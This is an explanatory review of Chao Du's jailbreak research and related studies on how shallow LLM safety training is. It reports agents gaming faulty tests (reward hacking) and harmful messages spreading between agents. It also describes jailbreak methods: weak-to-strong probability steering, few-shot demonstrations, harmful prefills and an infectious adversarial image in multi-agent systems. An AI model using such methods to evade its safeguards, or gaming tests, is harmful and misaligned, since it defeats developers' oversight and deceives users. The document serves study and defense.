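# What Chao Du's jailbreak research implies for the robustness of LLM safety alignment

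## Chao Du's three jailbreak studies and the terms needed to read them

Chao Du is a machine-learning researcher who, while at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, co-wrote three papers on jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The papers first appeared in 2024 and are usually called weak-to-strong jailbreaking, improved few-shot jailbreaking and Agent Smith. They concern safety alignment, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests while staying helpful on others. Each paper assumes the attacker has a different kind of access to the model, and its implications for the robustness of safety alignment depend heavily on that access.

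### Safety alignment, jailbreaks and how researchers score them

A large language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model draws each token in turn from these next-token probabilities. A model that has only been pretrained continues text whether or not it is harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, name the two most common ways to correct this. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains it toward answers that human raters prefer. Refusals come from this later training, which covers a much narrower range of text than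 pretraining.

A jailbreak is an input or an intervention that makes a safety-aligned model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a narrower definition suited to chat, in which the attacker replaces a prompt P that asks for forbidden behavior with a modified prompt P′ and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. Du's papers require the broader definition because the weak-to-strong attack leaves the prompt unchanged and alters how tokens are sampled.

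Jailbreak studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge rules that the model complied. The judge may be a person, a simple rule that looks for refusals, or another language model, and the rate depends heavily on what the judge counts as compliance. Wei and colleagues labeled each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They did not grade quality or accuracy, so an inaccurate answer still counted as a success for the attacker if it was on topic. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers for harm from 1 to 5, over 330 instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. Their "harmfulness rate" counted only answers rated 5. The same answers could easily score 90% under one scheme and much less under the other. Neither scheme measures whether an answer would help someone do harm in practice.

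What an attacker can do to a model depends largely on how its developer releases it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama family, run it, and alter its parameters, or weights. A hosted model is available only through its developer's service, where the developer can add protections beyond the model's own refusals, such as usage monitoring or a safeguard classifier (a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content). People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can leave out these protections, so its safety depends on alignment training alone. Users can alter some hosted models too. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo (train it further on their own data) without giving them the weights.

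### Du's career and his part in the papers

Du received his bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2014 and his PhD there in 2019, under Jun Zhu and Bo Zhang. His interest in attacks on machine learning predates the chatbots that jailbreaks target. ML Anthology, an index of publications in the field, lists two 2018 papers he wrote with Zhu and Tianyu Pang, one on a more robust kind of classifier and one, with a fourth author, on detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Jailbreaks grew out of that research, but Wei and colleagues point out that the older attacks cause a model to make errors, whereas a jailbreak draws out something the model is able to do. The index also lists a 2023 paper by Du on the robustness of models that handle both images and text and, after the three jailbreak studies, papers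 on further attacks and a 2025 paper on defense, *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*.

Even so, the three studies were not Du's personal program. He is the fourth of seven authors on the weak-to-strong paper, the third of six on the few-shot paper and the fourth of eight on *Agent Smith*. In a footnote, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) names Pang as the project's leader and states that Xiangming Gu and Xiaosen Zheng did the work during internships at Sea AI Lab. Zheng, again as an intern, is first author of the few-shot paper. The weak-to-strong paper's lead authors, Xuandong Zhao and Xianjun Yang, were at Berkeley and Santa Barbara.

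On his homepage, Du says his goal is to understand what intelligence is and how it arises. The publications he selects there cover generative models and reinforcement learning, and include none of the three jailbreak papers. His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and research, does include them and lists "Trustworthy ML" as one of his two interests. The claims in the papers therefore belong to the teams that wrote them. Pang, who also co-wrote all three and led at least one, connects them as much as Du does.

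### Earlier jailbreaks and what the three papers added

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people spread handmade jailbreaks on social media. To explain why these worked, Wei and colleagues proposed two ways safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request for which refusing would conflict strongly with the first two aims. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining is broader than safety training, so a model can understand many kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover.

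To test the theory, they built attacks from each principle and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 through the chat interface, where they could not change the developer's standing instructions or the earlier messages. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts, and on all 32 in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, in which developers deliberately look for a model's weaknesses. In control experiments, they changed the ingredient that should make an attack work according to the theory, and the attack stopped working. This is better evidence for the theory than a high success rate alone. They concluded that larger models would not fix the problem, because the conflict of aims lies in the training objective and a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to cover.

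Researchers still use the two-factor explanation, though they have not fully confirmed it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the reasons for these failures "insufficiently understood" and the two factors a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization again by combining attacks that a model withstands individually.

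In the same summer of 2023, researchers automated the creation of jailbreaks. A program could search for a prompt that would jailbreak an open-weight model, and the prompts it found often worked on the hosted systems ChatGPT, Bard and Claude too, even though the search had never used them. The search required a lot of computation, and the prompts it produced were mostly gibberish. Many could be caught by a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability.

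That autumn two groups found that fine-tuning could cheaply undo safety training. Qi and colleagues paid less than $0.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's service, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less. *Shadow Alignment*, published the same month, reports a similar result on eight open models from five organizations, using 100 examples and one hour on a single graphics processor. It also reports that the altered models still answered ordinary questions properly.

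Fine-tuning a very large model takes a lot of computing power, so in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small model without safety training could instead steer a much larger one whose safety training was intact. The attacker must be able to read and alter the large model's next-token probabilities while it generates text. The paper appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024 and at the main conference in July 2025. The team also compared safe and unsafe models token by token using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. A gap confined mainly to the first few tokens of an answer would indicate shallow alignment, meaning that training changed how the model begins its reply but little of what follows.

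The few-shot paper responds to a different earlier paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024). Anil and colleagues filled a prompt with hundreds of examples of bad behavior, and the model tended to continue the pattern. The attack became possible only when developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anil and colleagues found that the attack's effectiveness followed a power law in the number of examples, and that it worked on the most widely used hosted models.

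Most open-weight models of the time had context windows too small for hundreds of examples. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (NeurIPS 2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues therefore asked whether a handful of demonstrations could jailbreak a model within a window of 8,192 tokens or fewer. Earlier few-shot jailbreaks had almost never succeeded against well-aligned models. The attacker in this study writes the prompt and improves it using the target's output probabilities, without changing the weights. Because the demonstrations remain readable text, the researchers also tested the attack against defenses that had stopped the gibberish prompts, including the perplexity filter.

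Agent Smith moves from single conversations to systems in which many agents talk to one another, which developers were building by early 2024. An agent is a model that keeps a memory, uses tools and acts over several steps. Gu and colleagues asked whether an attacker who had compromised one agent could leave it to compromise the rest, an attack they called an infectious jailbreak. Their agents chat in random pairs and exchange images, and the attacker places a specially prepared image in one agent's memory. The attack resembles prompt injection, in which an agent reads material with hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user.

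All the agents run on LLaVA-1.5 and differ only in the name, gender and personality given in their instructions. The attacker needs access to that model to prepare the image. Gu and colleagues released the study on 13 February 2024 and presented it at ICML the same year. Its new element was a mathematical analysis of how the infection spreads, borrowed from the study of epidemics. The analysis uses an infection rate, the chance that a compromised agent infects its partner in a chat, and a recovery rate, the chance that a compromised agent loses the infection in a given round. Gu and colleagues measure the share of agents that both carry the image and behave harmfully, rather than an attack success rate over a list of requests.

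### What each attacker needs

| Study | What the attacker controls or sees | Who has such access |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Messages in a chat window | Any user of a hosted model |
| Anil and colleagues | One very long prompt | Users of hosted models with long context windows |
| Qi and colleagues | Training data for fine-tuning | Holders of open weights, customers of a fine-tuning service |
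| Zhao and colleagues | Next-token probabilities, altered during writing | Holders of open weights |
| Zheng and colleagues | The prompt, plus output probabilities to improve it | Holders of open weights, possibly users of services that reveal probabilities |
| Gu and colleagues | One agent's memory, plus the model that all the agents share | Someone who can run the same model and reach one agent |

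Zhao and colleagues compare attacks by the access and computation they require. They count forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model, and backward passes, the heavier computations used in training. Automated prompt search takes at least about 1,000 forward and 100 backward passes, fine-tuning takes about 100 backward passes, and their own attack takes a single forward pass. That single pass covers only the large target model and leaves out the work of obtaining the small unsafe one. Their list of what an attacker might modify (the input, the developer's instructions, the weights, the settings for drawing text) also omits the next-token probabilities, which their attack modifies, so the attack looks less demanding than it is. They suggest that it could extend to hosted services that disclose some of those probabilities, but they did not try it on one.

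Anyone who can change an open-weight model's output probabilities during generation already has its weights, and could use 2023 methods to fine-tune away its refusals. For that person, the weak-to-strong attack is more a way to save computation than a new ability, though the saving is large for a 70-billion-parameter model. The few-shot attack is of little practical use to them for the same reason. It would matter more against a system where the attacker controls only the prompt, but its success there would depend on whether a prompt tuned on one model works on another.

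## Laboratory experiments on single models: how deep safety training goes

The weak-to-strong paper starts by comparing a safe model and an unsafe one token by token. The safe model was the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (7B). Zhao and colleagues made the unsafe one by fine-tuning that same model on harmful questions and answers until it complied with more than 95% of malicious questions.

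At position $t$ in an answer, both models have the same question $q$ and the same earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The safe model gives each possible next token $y$ a probability $P$, and the unsafe model gives it a probability $Q$. The KL divergence at that position is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \parallel Q_t) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{P(y \mid q, y_{<t})}{Q(y \mid q, y_{<t})}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. If the safe model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the unsafe model gives 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.05) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.95), or about 2.91 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 against 0.5 and 0.5, it is about 0.02. In that case an attacker who wants the safe model to act like the unsafe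 one has very little left to change.

Averaged over 500 samples, the measured divergence between the two models was highest at the first tokens and fell as the answer went on. The models also shared over half of their ten most likely tokens, and this overlap grew with length. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign of shallow alignment. But the divergence also fell during answers to general questions, so some of the decline is probably unrelated to safety. As an answer gets longer, the existing text increasingly determines the next token in either model.

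### What the weak-to-strong attack achieved

The attack uses a small safe model and a small unsafe one to steer a large model's next-token probabilities as it generates text. On AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, it raised Llama 2 70B's compliance rate from 0.2% to 99.2%. Steering with a model of just 1.3 billion parameters raised it to 74%.

The unsafe 7B model complied with 96.5% of the AdvBench requests by itself, so an attacker who only wanted compliance already had it. The attacker mainly gains the 70B model's greater ability. An automatic scoring model rated the harmfulness of the attacked 70B model's answers at 3.90, against 3.36 for the unsafe 7B model. The difference is real but much smaller than the jump in compliance from 0.2% to 99.2% suggests.

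The attack's success also depends heavily on how the small helper model became unsafe. When the helper was a base model, which has only been pretrained, the attack succeeded against Llama 2 70B 35.7% of the time. Most of the attack's strength therefore came from fine-tuning the helper on harmful answers, which researchers already knew in 2023 to be cheap and effective.

Zhao and colleagues report success rates above 99% on five models from three organizations, but three of the five had weak safety training. Before any attack, Vicuna 13B complied with 85% of the AdvBench requests, InternLM 20B with 92.1% and Baichuan2 13B with 67.7%. Only the two Llama 2 models refused reliably, so the evidence about strong safety training comes from a single family released in 2023. Without an attack, Llama 2 13B complied with 1.3% of the English AdvBench requests, but on a separate set of 200 questions it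 complied with 38% in French and 78.5% in Chinese, as one would expect from mismatched generalization.

The team also tried a defense, which trained Llama 2 13B away from 200 harmful answers. According to the paper's introduction, this cut attack success by 20%. In the results section, however, the drop is only 5–10% for the weak-to-strong attack and 20–40% for attacks that only change the settings used to sample text. Since the weak-to-strong attack had succeeded almost every time before the defense, it remained largely effective.

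### The few-shot attack and seven added defenses

Zheng and colleagues tested safety training by putting demonstrations in the prompt, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. Llama-2-7B complied with 96% of the requests when given four or eight demonstrations, but with only 38% when eight were picked at random. Llama 3 8B generally needed more demonstrations but also ended above 90%. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 complied with 86% of requests after two demonstrations. Each request counts for two percentage points, so small differences between these rates mean little.

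They then added seven defenses to Llama-2-7B, one at a time. With eight demonstrations, the attack still succeeded on 86–96% of requests against each defense, and the perplexity filter made no difference.

With two demonstrations, the undefended model complied with 58% of requests. SmoothLLM, which scrambles part of the prompt, reduced this to between 2% and 10%, and a defense that adds examples of refusals reduced it to between 16% and 38%. Two other defenses seemed to increase compliance. It was 74% with an added safety reminder, possibly because the reminder altered Llama 2's default instructions, and 82% with a safeguard classifier, though the team had adapted the attack to the classifier. If Zheng and colleagues had stopped at two demonstrations, SmoothLLM would have looked like a solution, even though an attacker could get past it with a longer prompt.

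Examples of good behavior are not a dependable defense either. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added three harmless exchanges or three refusals to two kinds of safety instruction and tried six known jailbreaks. When the instruction described the model's role ("a safe assistant"), the examples raised the share of safe answers by up to 4.5 percentage points. When it described the model's task, they lowered the share by up to 21.2 points. Over all four datasets, however, the average effect was slightly negative for both kinds of instruction, so the contrast between them is less clean than the paper suggests. For role instructions with harmless examples, the negative average is due to one model running in reasoning mode, while the other four models gained only about 0.8 points.

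### How far to trust the automatic judges

Zheng and colleagues scored every answer twice, once with a rule that looks for refusal phrases and once with a version of Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier. The two mostly agreed. But for attacks with two demonstrations against one form of SmoothLLM, the success rate was 90% by the rule and 4% by the classifier. A likely reason is that scrambled prompts often lead to muddled answers with neither a refusal nor harmful content. The classifier's figure is more believable here, and any study that relies on the rule alone could be badly wrong in the same situation.

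Another limitation is that the model wrote at most 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, in the main few-shot experiments. That is enough to show whether it starts to comply, but not whether it would have finished or whether the finished answer would have been useful.

Zhao and colleagues' results also show that attacks with similar compliance rates can differ considerably in how harmful the resulting answers are. Trying many sampling settings got Llama 2 13B to comply with about 94% of the AdvBench requests, and the weak-to-strong attack got it to comply with 99.4%, but the harm scores were 2.54 and 3.85 respectively. Those scores, too, come from automatic judges.

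Du, Zheng and Pang later co-wrote *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, often called the "Null Models" paper, which was presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. They built a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the question, and it still received high scores from automatic judges of answer quality. The paper did not test judges of harm. Its trick also requires text written to fool the judge, and ordinary jailbroken answers are not written for that purpose. The paper gives a reason to check automatic scores by hand, but it doesn't overturn the jailbreak results.

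### Testing the shallow-alignment explanation

A falling KL curve fits shallow alignment, but it can't show that shallowness is why attacks work. For that, someone has to change the depth and see whether the attacks get weaker. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, did this in a paper presented at ICLR in 2025. (Xiangyu Qi had also led the 2023 fine-tuning study.)

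They first tested how little it takes to make a model look safe. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The base version, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers forced the base version to begin with a short refusal, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. Pretraining had already taught the model how refusals continue, so safety training could achieve most of its visible effect by changing only the opening words.

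Training might go no further than this because the probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first factor to 0, the product is 0 even when the second factor is still 1. The model then passes any test in which it generates its own opening words, but what it would write after a different opening has not changed.

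The researchers checked this by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer themselves. Llama-2-7B carried on harmfully in 42.1% of cases after five such tokens and in 57% after forty. They then trained the model further on 256 harmful requests, including examples in which an answer starts out harmful and breaks off into a refusal. This raised the KL divergence from the base model at later positions, and it changed the success of three kinds of attack:

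| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated prompt search, 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automated prompt search, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

This is the best evidence that the depth of safety training matters, since the same model became harder to attack after deeper training. The extra training made the model only slightly less helpful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

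The gains were largest where the test most resembled the training. The new training examples included harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, so a test with 40 was well within the range used in training. Automated prompt search still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, which suggests that shallowness is only part of what that attack exploits. The deepened model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, and Qi and colleagues warn that attackers may find ways around the method. They tested three attacks, but not Du's weak-to-strong or few-shot jailbreaks, so the idea that deeper training would stop either one is still an inference.

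### Later work on depth

The problem persisted after Llama 2. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens to a range of models. On AdvBench, 25 tokens cut refusals from about 100% to below 10%, including in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports the same weakness in all the major open-weight models of early 2026.

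Zhang and colleagues also tested models deepened by Qi's method. After 500 harmful tokens, a deepened Gemma 2 9B refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version almost never refused. So the training still helps with longer openings than it covered, but its effect weakens. They counted a refusal only if a refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, which would miss cases where the model changed the subject instead.

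Their most interesting result is that a simple classifier could tell harmful text from harmless with over 99.5% accuracy by reading a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes before it produces a token. The classifier stayed reliable thousands of tokens into an answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety alignment persists at any depth but fails to reach the output. That conclusion may be too strong, because a model could learn to distinguish harmful text in pretraining without being disposed to stop producing it. Still, the result means that a low KL divergence late in an answer is weak evidence about what information the model has available there.

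Researchers disagree about why training concentrates on the first tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to training on sequences, where early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they affect every later prediction. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue instead that once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so there is little left to learn. They prove a version of this. If the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities (how strongly they respond to a small change in the weights) is less than C√(2ε), where C is a constant, so the gradient approaches 0 as ε does.

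In Lyu and colleagues' own measurements, however, the probabilities leveled off around 0.5. With ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which is too loose to rule anything out. They acknowledge that their data support only a weaker form of the assumption. Their explanation is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it for real models.

They also argue that the right thing to measure is whether a model can recover from a harmful passage wherever it occurs, rather than how deep its safety training goes. In their experiments, a short harmful passage placed in the middle of a refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful, even after a long stretch of refusing. A model whose safety training reaches many tokens deep might therefore still fail if something disrupts its answer later on.

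Several teams have nonetheless extended the effects of training further into the answer. The staged training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training at positions 20 to 100, averaged over three models. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before answering and reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout the answer on safety data but low on general data.

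*ShallowDefend* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such curves. Its method has the model assess a request and commit to a decision before it replies. The aligned model differs from the base model at every position, but so does an unaligned model in the same experiment, because both delay answering while the base model answers immediately. High divergence deep into an answer can therefore reflect a change of format unrelated to safety. Attack success rates are better evidence than KL curves, and Qi and colleagues' experiment is convincing because it includes both.

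The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also finds only limited support for the broader claim that safety training is superficial. The evidence is compatible with that claim in selected models, but it is not enough to show that training changes only style or leaves a model's core reasoning untouched.

### Du's later work on defense

In their own work on defending against jailbreaks, *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), Du and Pang tried to widen the range of prompts that a model refuses rather than make its refusals deeper. One model generates jailbreak prompts, and a second model, the defender, trains on refusals to the prompts that worked. The first model then searches for new ones. This method targets mismatched generalization, one of the two factors in the 2023 theory.

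The defender was a model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks. At first the attacking model succeeded on 73% of 100 requests, with eight tries at each. After one round of training the defender, that rate fell to 4%. It rose to 9% after the attacker adapted, and a second round of training the defender brought it down to 7%. The low rate after the attacker adapted is encouraging, though two rounds are a short trial for a method meant to run indefinitely.

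The defender did less well against an attack from outside the loop. A published method that had succeeded every time against the original defender still succeeded 96% of the time after the first round and 38% after the second. The judges disagreed here as well. An automatic judge classified most of the attempts on the original defender as failures, while a fixed rule counted them as successes. All of these tests used only prompts, so they don't measure robustness to an attacker who can alter next-token probabilities, as in the weak-to-strong attack.

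Average performance on eleven general tests hardly changed, at 56.2% before and 56.3% after. But accuracy fell from 75.4% to 68.5% on grade-school math and from 60.1% to 54.1% on following instructions, while scores rose on one coding test and on detecting hate speech.

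## Mathematics and simulation of many agents: how one compromise spreads

Agent Smith starts with one agent already compromised, which is where the experiments on single models end. Gu and colleagues used a short equation and a set of simulations to work out how far the harm would spread from that agent.

### The spread equation

Each simulated agent keeps a history of its recent chats and an album of recent images. In every round, the agents split at random into questioners and answerers, then pair off. The questioner picks an image from its album and sends it with a question about it. The answerer replies and saves the image in its own album. Slight alterations to the attacker's image make questioners likely to pick it and make both agents produce harmful text. An album holds a fixed number of images, so an agent loses the attacker's image once enough newer ones arrive.

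Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the image. In a random pair, the chance that the questioner carries it and the answerer does not is $c(1-c)$, and the image then takes hold with probability $\beta$, the infection rate. With $N$ agents there are $N/2$ pairs, so a round produces about $(N/2)\,\beta c(1-c)$ new carriers. Dividing by $N$ gives $\beta c(1-c)/2$. The factor of one half is there because only half the agents are answerers in any round, and only answerers can catch the infection. Meanwhile each carrier loses the image with probability $\gamma$, the recovery rate, which removes a share $\gamma c$. Together these give

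$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

The share stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at $c = 0$ and at $c = 1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. The second value is positive only if $\beta > 2\gamma$. If $\beta \le 2\gamma$, the infection dies out no matter how many agents carried the image at the start.

While infection is rare, a carrier infects about $\beta/2$ others per round and stays infected for about $1/\gamma$ rounds, so it infects about $\beta/(2\gamma)$ others in total. The threshold is the point where this number equals 1, and above it the infection grows, as with the reproduction number of a disease.

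With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, for example, each early carrier infects 4.5 others, and the share of carriers settles at $1 - 0.2/0.9$, or about 78%. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.45 or more would end the spread. A defense could also lower $\beta$. Gu and colleagues propose $\beta \le 2\gamma$ as a test for any defense.

The equation also gives the speed of the spread. Early on, $c$ grows roughly in proportion to $e^{(\beta-2\gamma)t/2}$, so the time for one carrier to infect a given share of $N$ agents grows with the logarithm of $N$. An attacker who compromised agents one at a time would need a number of rounds proportional to $N$.

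### What the simulations found

Most of the simulations used 256 agents and started with the image in one agent's album. By round 8, between 10% and 14% of the agents were behaving harmfully. By round 24, at least 98% were doing so in every setting in the main comparison, including one that made the agents' conversations more varied. Compromising one agent per round reached only an eighth of them in 32 rounds.

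Two simple forms of prompt injection, one with instructions written into an image and the other with instructions in text, infected no agents. The prepared image was much more effective on these models, but this result doesn't rule out attacks that spread through text. Later the same year, Lee and Tiwari (2024) demonstrated prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent.

The attack also failed in some runs where the image was altered only very slightly. The image kept passing between albums in those runs, but the agents carrying it often stopped producing the harmful text. Gu and colleagues counted only exact matches with their target text, and some agents wrote something close to it, so the reported figures may understate the harm.

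Smaller albums slowed the spread. With room for only two images, 44% to 56% of the agents were behaving harmfully at round 16, compared with 78% to 90% with room for ten. The infection still passed 90% by about round 24, more than the equation predicts. An agent receives a new image about every other round, so it would replace a two-image album in about four rounds, for a recovery rate near 0.25. Even with $\beta = 1$, the equation then gives a long-run share of only 50%. The actual share was probably higher because, once infection is common, agents receive new copies of the image before the old one drops out, which lowers the recovery rate. The equation treats this rate as constant, so it is better at predicting whether an infection will take off than what share of agents it will eventually reach.

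### The million-agent run

The paper is best known for its simulation of one million agents, in which nearly all were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. The caption of its opening figure and the summary Gu and colleagues posted on their lab's website both describe the attacker placing the image in the memory of one randomly chosen agent. According to the paper's experimental section, however, they put the image into the albums of 1,024 agents to save computation. The title's reference to "a single image" is still accurate because all 1,024 albums received the same one.

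Starting from one agent would have taken longer. In the ideal case, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the equation gives $2 \ln 1024$, or about 14 extra rounds, to get from one carrier to 1,024. Counting round by round gives about 17, because the number of carriers can grow by at most half per round on average. A single-agent start would then have needed between 40 and 50 rounds, which is still very fast for a million agents. The claim that the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the number of agents therefore still holds. Single-agent starts did succeed with 256 and 1,024 agents, but Gu and colleagues did not run one with a million.

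### What Agent Smith can show about safety training

The agents' model, LLaVA-1.5, had some safety training. When Gu and colleagues gave the 7B version 574 harmful strings, it responded acceptably to 95% of them. But that is a mild test, and LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna, which complied with most harmful requests in the weak-to-strong experiments even without an attack. The simulations therefore can't show how a strongly aligned model would have done.

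To prepare the image, the attacker also needed access to the agents' model and to the software that picks images from albums. The attack still worked when half the agents used LLaVA-1.5 and half used InstructBLIP, but the attacker had prepared the image against both models. The simulations don't show how much harder the attack would be for someone who didn't know which models the agents used.

The random pairing also lets an infection reach any part of the population within a few rounds, whereas real agents mostly deal with the same few colleagues, tools and users. Much of the spread follows from another rule of the simulation, that an agent saves any image it receives without checking its source. Deeper safety training might reduce the harmful text, but the image could still travel from album to album, as it did in the failed runs. Agent Smith is therefore evidence about the design of agent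 systems more than about the depth of alignment.

### Defenses against the spreading image

Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defense that meets their threshold. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, proposed one that needs only a few protected agents. When a protected agent suspects that an image is harmful, it makes a harmless "cure" image that other agents will pick in preference to the attacker's. The cure then spreads in the same way as the infection. They tested it on 128 agents, four of them protected, against four versions of the attack:

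| Share of agents | Without Cowpox | With Cowpox |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving harmfully in round 32 | 81–91% | 51–64% |
| Behaving harmfully in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Infected at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

Cowpox ends the outbreak, but only after most agents have been infected. That may be acceptable if the harm is offensive text in a chat log, but much less so if an infected agent can send money or delete files. Wu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense, which caused a second, smaller outbreak. They acknowledge that they tested in only one environment and that the cure can make the agents' conversations monotonous.

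In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) criticized Cowpox mainly for that monotony. In their method, each agent privately simulates future chats as several different characters. If the characters keep picking the same image and giving similar answers, the agent treats itself as infected and deletes the suspect images. In simulations with 128 agents, at most 5.47% were ever infected.

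This is a much better result than Cowpox's because the agents act before the infection spreads. But the method requires extra simulated conversations for every agent, and it wrongly flagged about 7% of healthy cases in the border-attack tests. It also relies on infected agents behaving alike, so an infection that produced more varied behavior would probably be harder to detect.

### Infection by persuasion

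Newer experiments use ordinary messages instead of prepared images, so the receiving agent has to be persuaded. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six an idea to promote while the others worked on a coding project. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file ended up containing text that advocated the idea.

The shape of the network made a large difference. When the first agent could message everyone, some ideas took over the team. When it could message only one other agent, which could message the rest, far fewer agents adopted the ideas. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also used six agents and two network shapes, but with a hidden bias instead of an open message. The bias weakened with distance from the first agent but persisted throughout the network.

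Papadopoulos and colleagues then tested longer chains, in which each infected agent met a new one and remembered nothing between sessions except what it had saved in files. For messages that included an action to carry out, the infection rate dropped slightly at first and then stayed roughly constant along the chain. Agents that had copied the message into their own standing instructions infected the next agent in 55% of attempts. Agent Smith's threshold, put another way, is that a message that succeeds with probability $p$ will spread if each infected agent meets more than $1/p$ others. At 55%, two meetings would be enough.

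Safety training made a clear difference in these experiments. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages and often warned the other agent instead of passing them on. But more capable models were not always more resistant, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to those messages as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The most effective defense was a short paragraph in the agent's instructions warning about self-spreading ideas. It stopped nearly all transmission, even when the team tried to develop messages to overcome it. The warning works because the agent has to decide to cooperate. There is less reason to expect it to work against Agent Smith's image, which doesn't depend on persuading the agent.

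Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for such messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. So far, the evidence for large outbreaks comes from experiments, with no documented case among deployed agents.

### Infection by example

Bad behavior can also spread when nobody is promoting it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and told them not to cheat by writing code specifically to pass the test. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

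The outbreak began with one cheater that Vaid planted in each network, though no one tampered with the agents' inputs to break their safety training. In a separate experiment with smaller teams and no planted cheater, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. This was largely due to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

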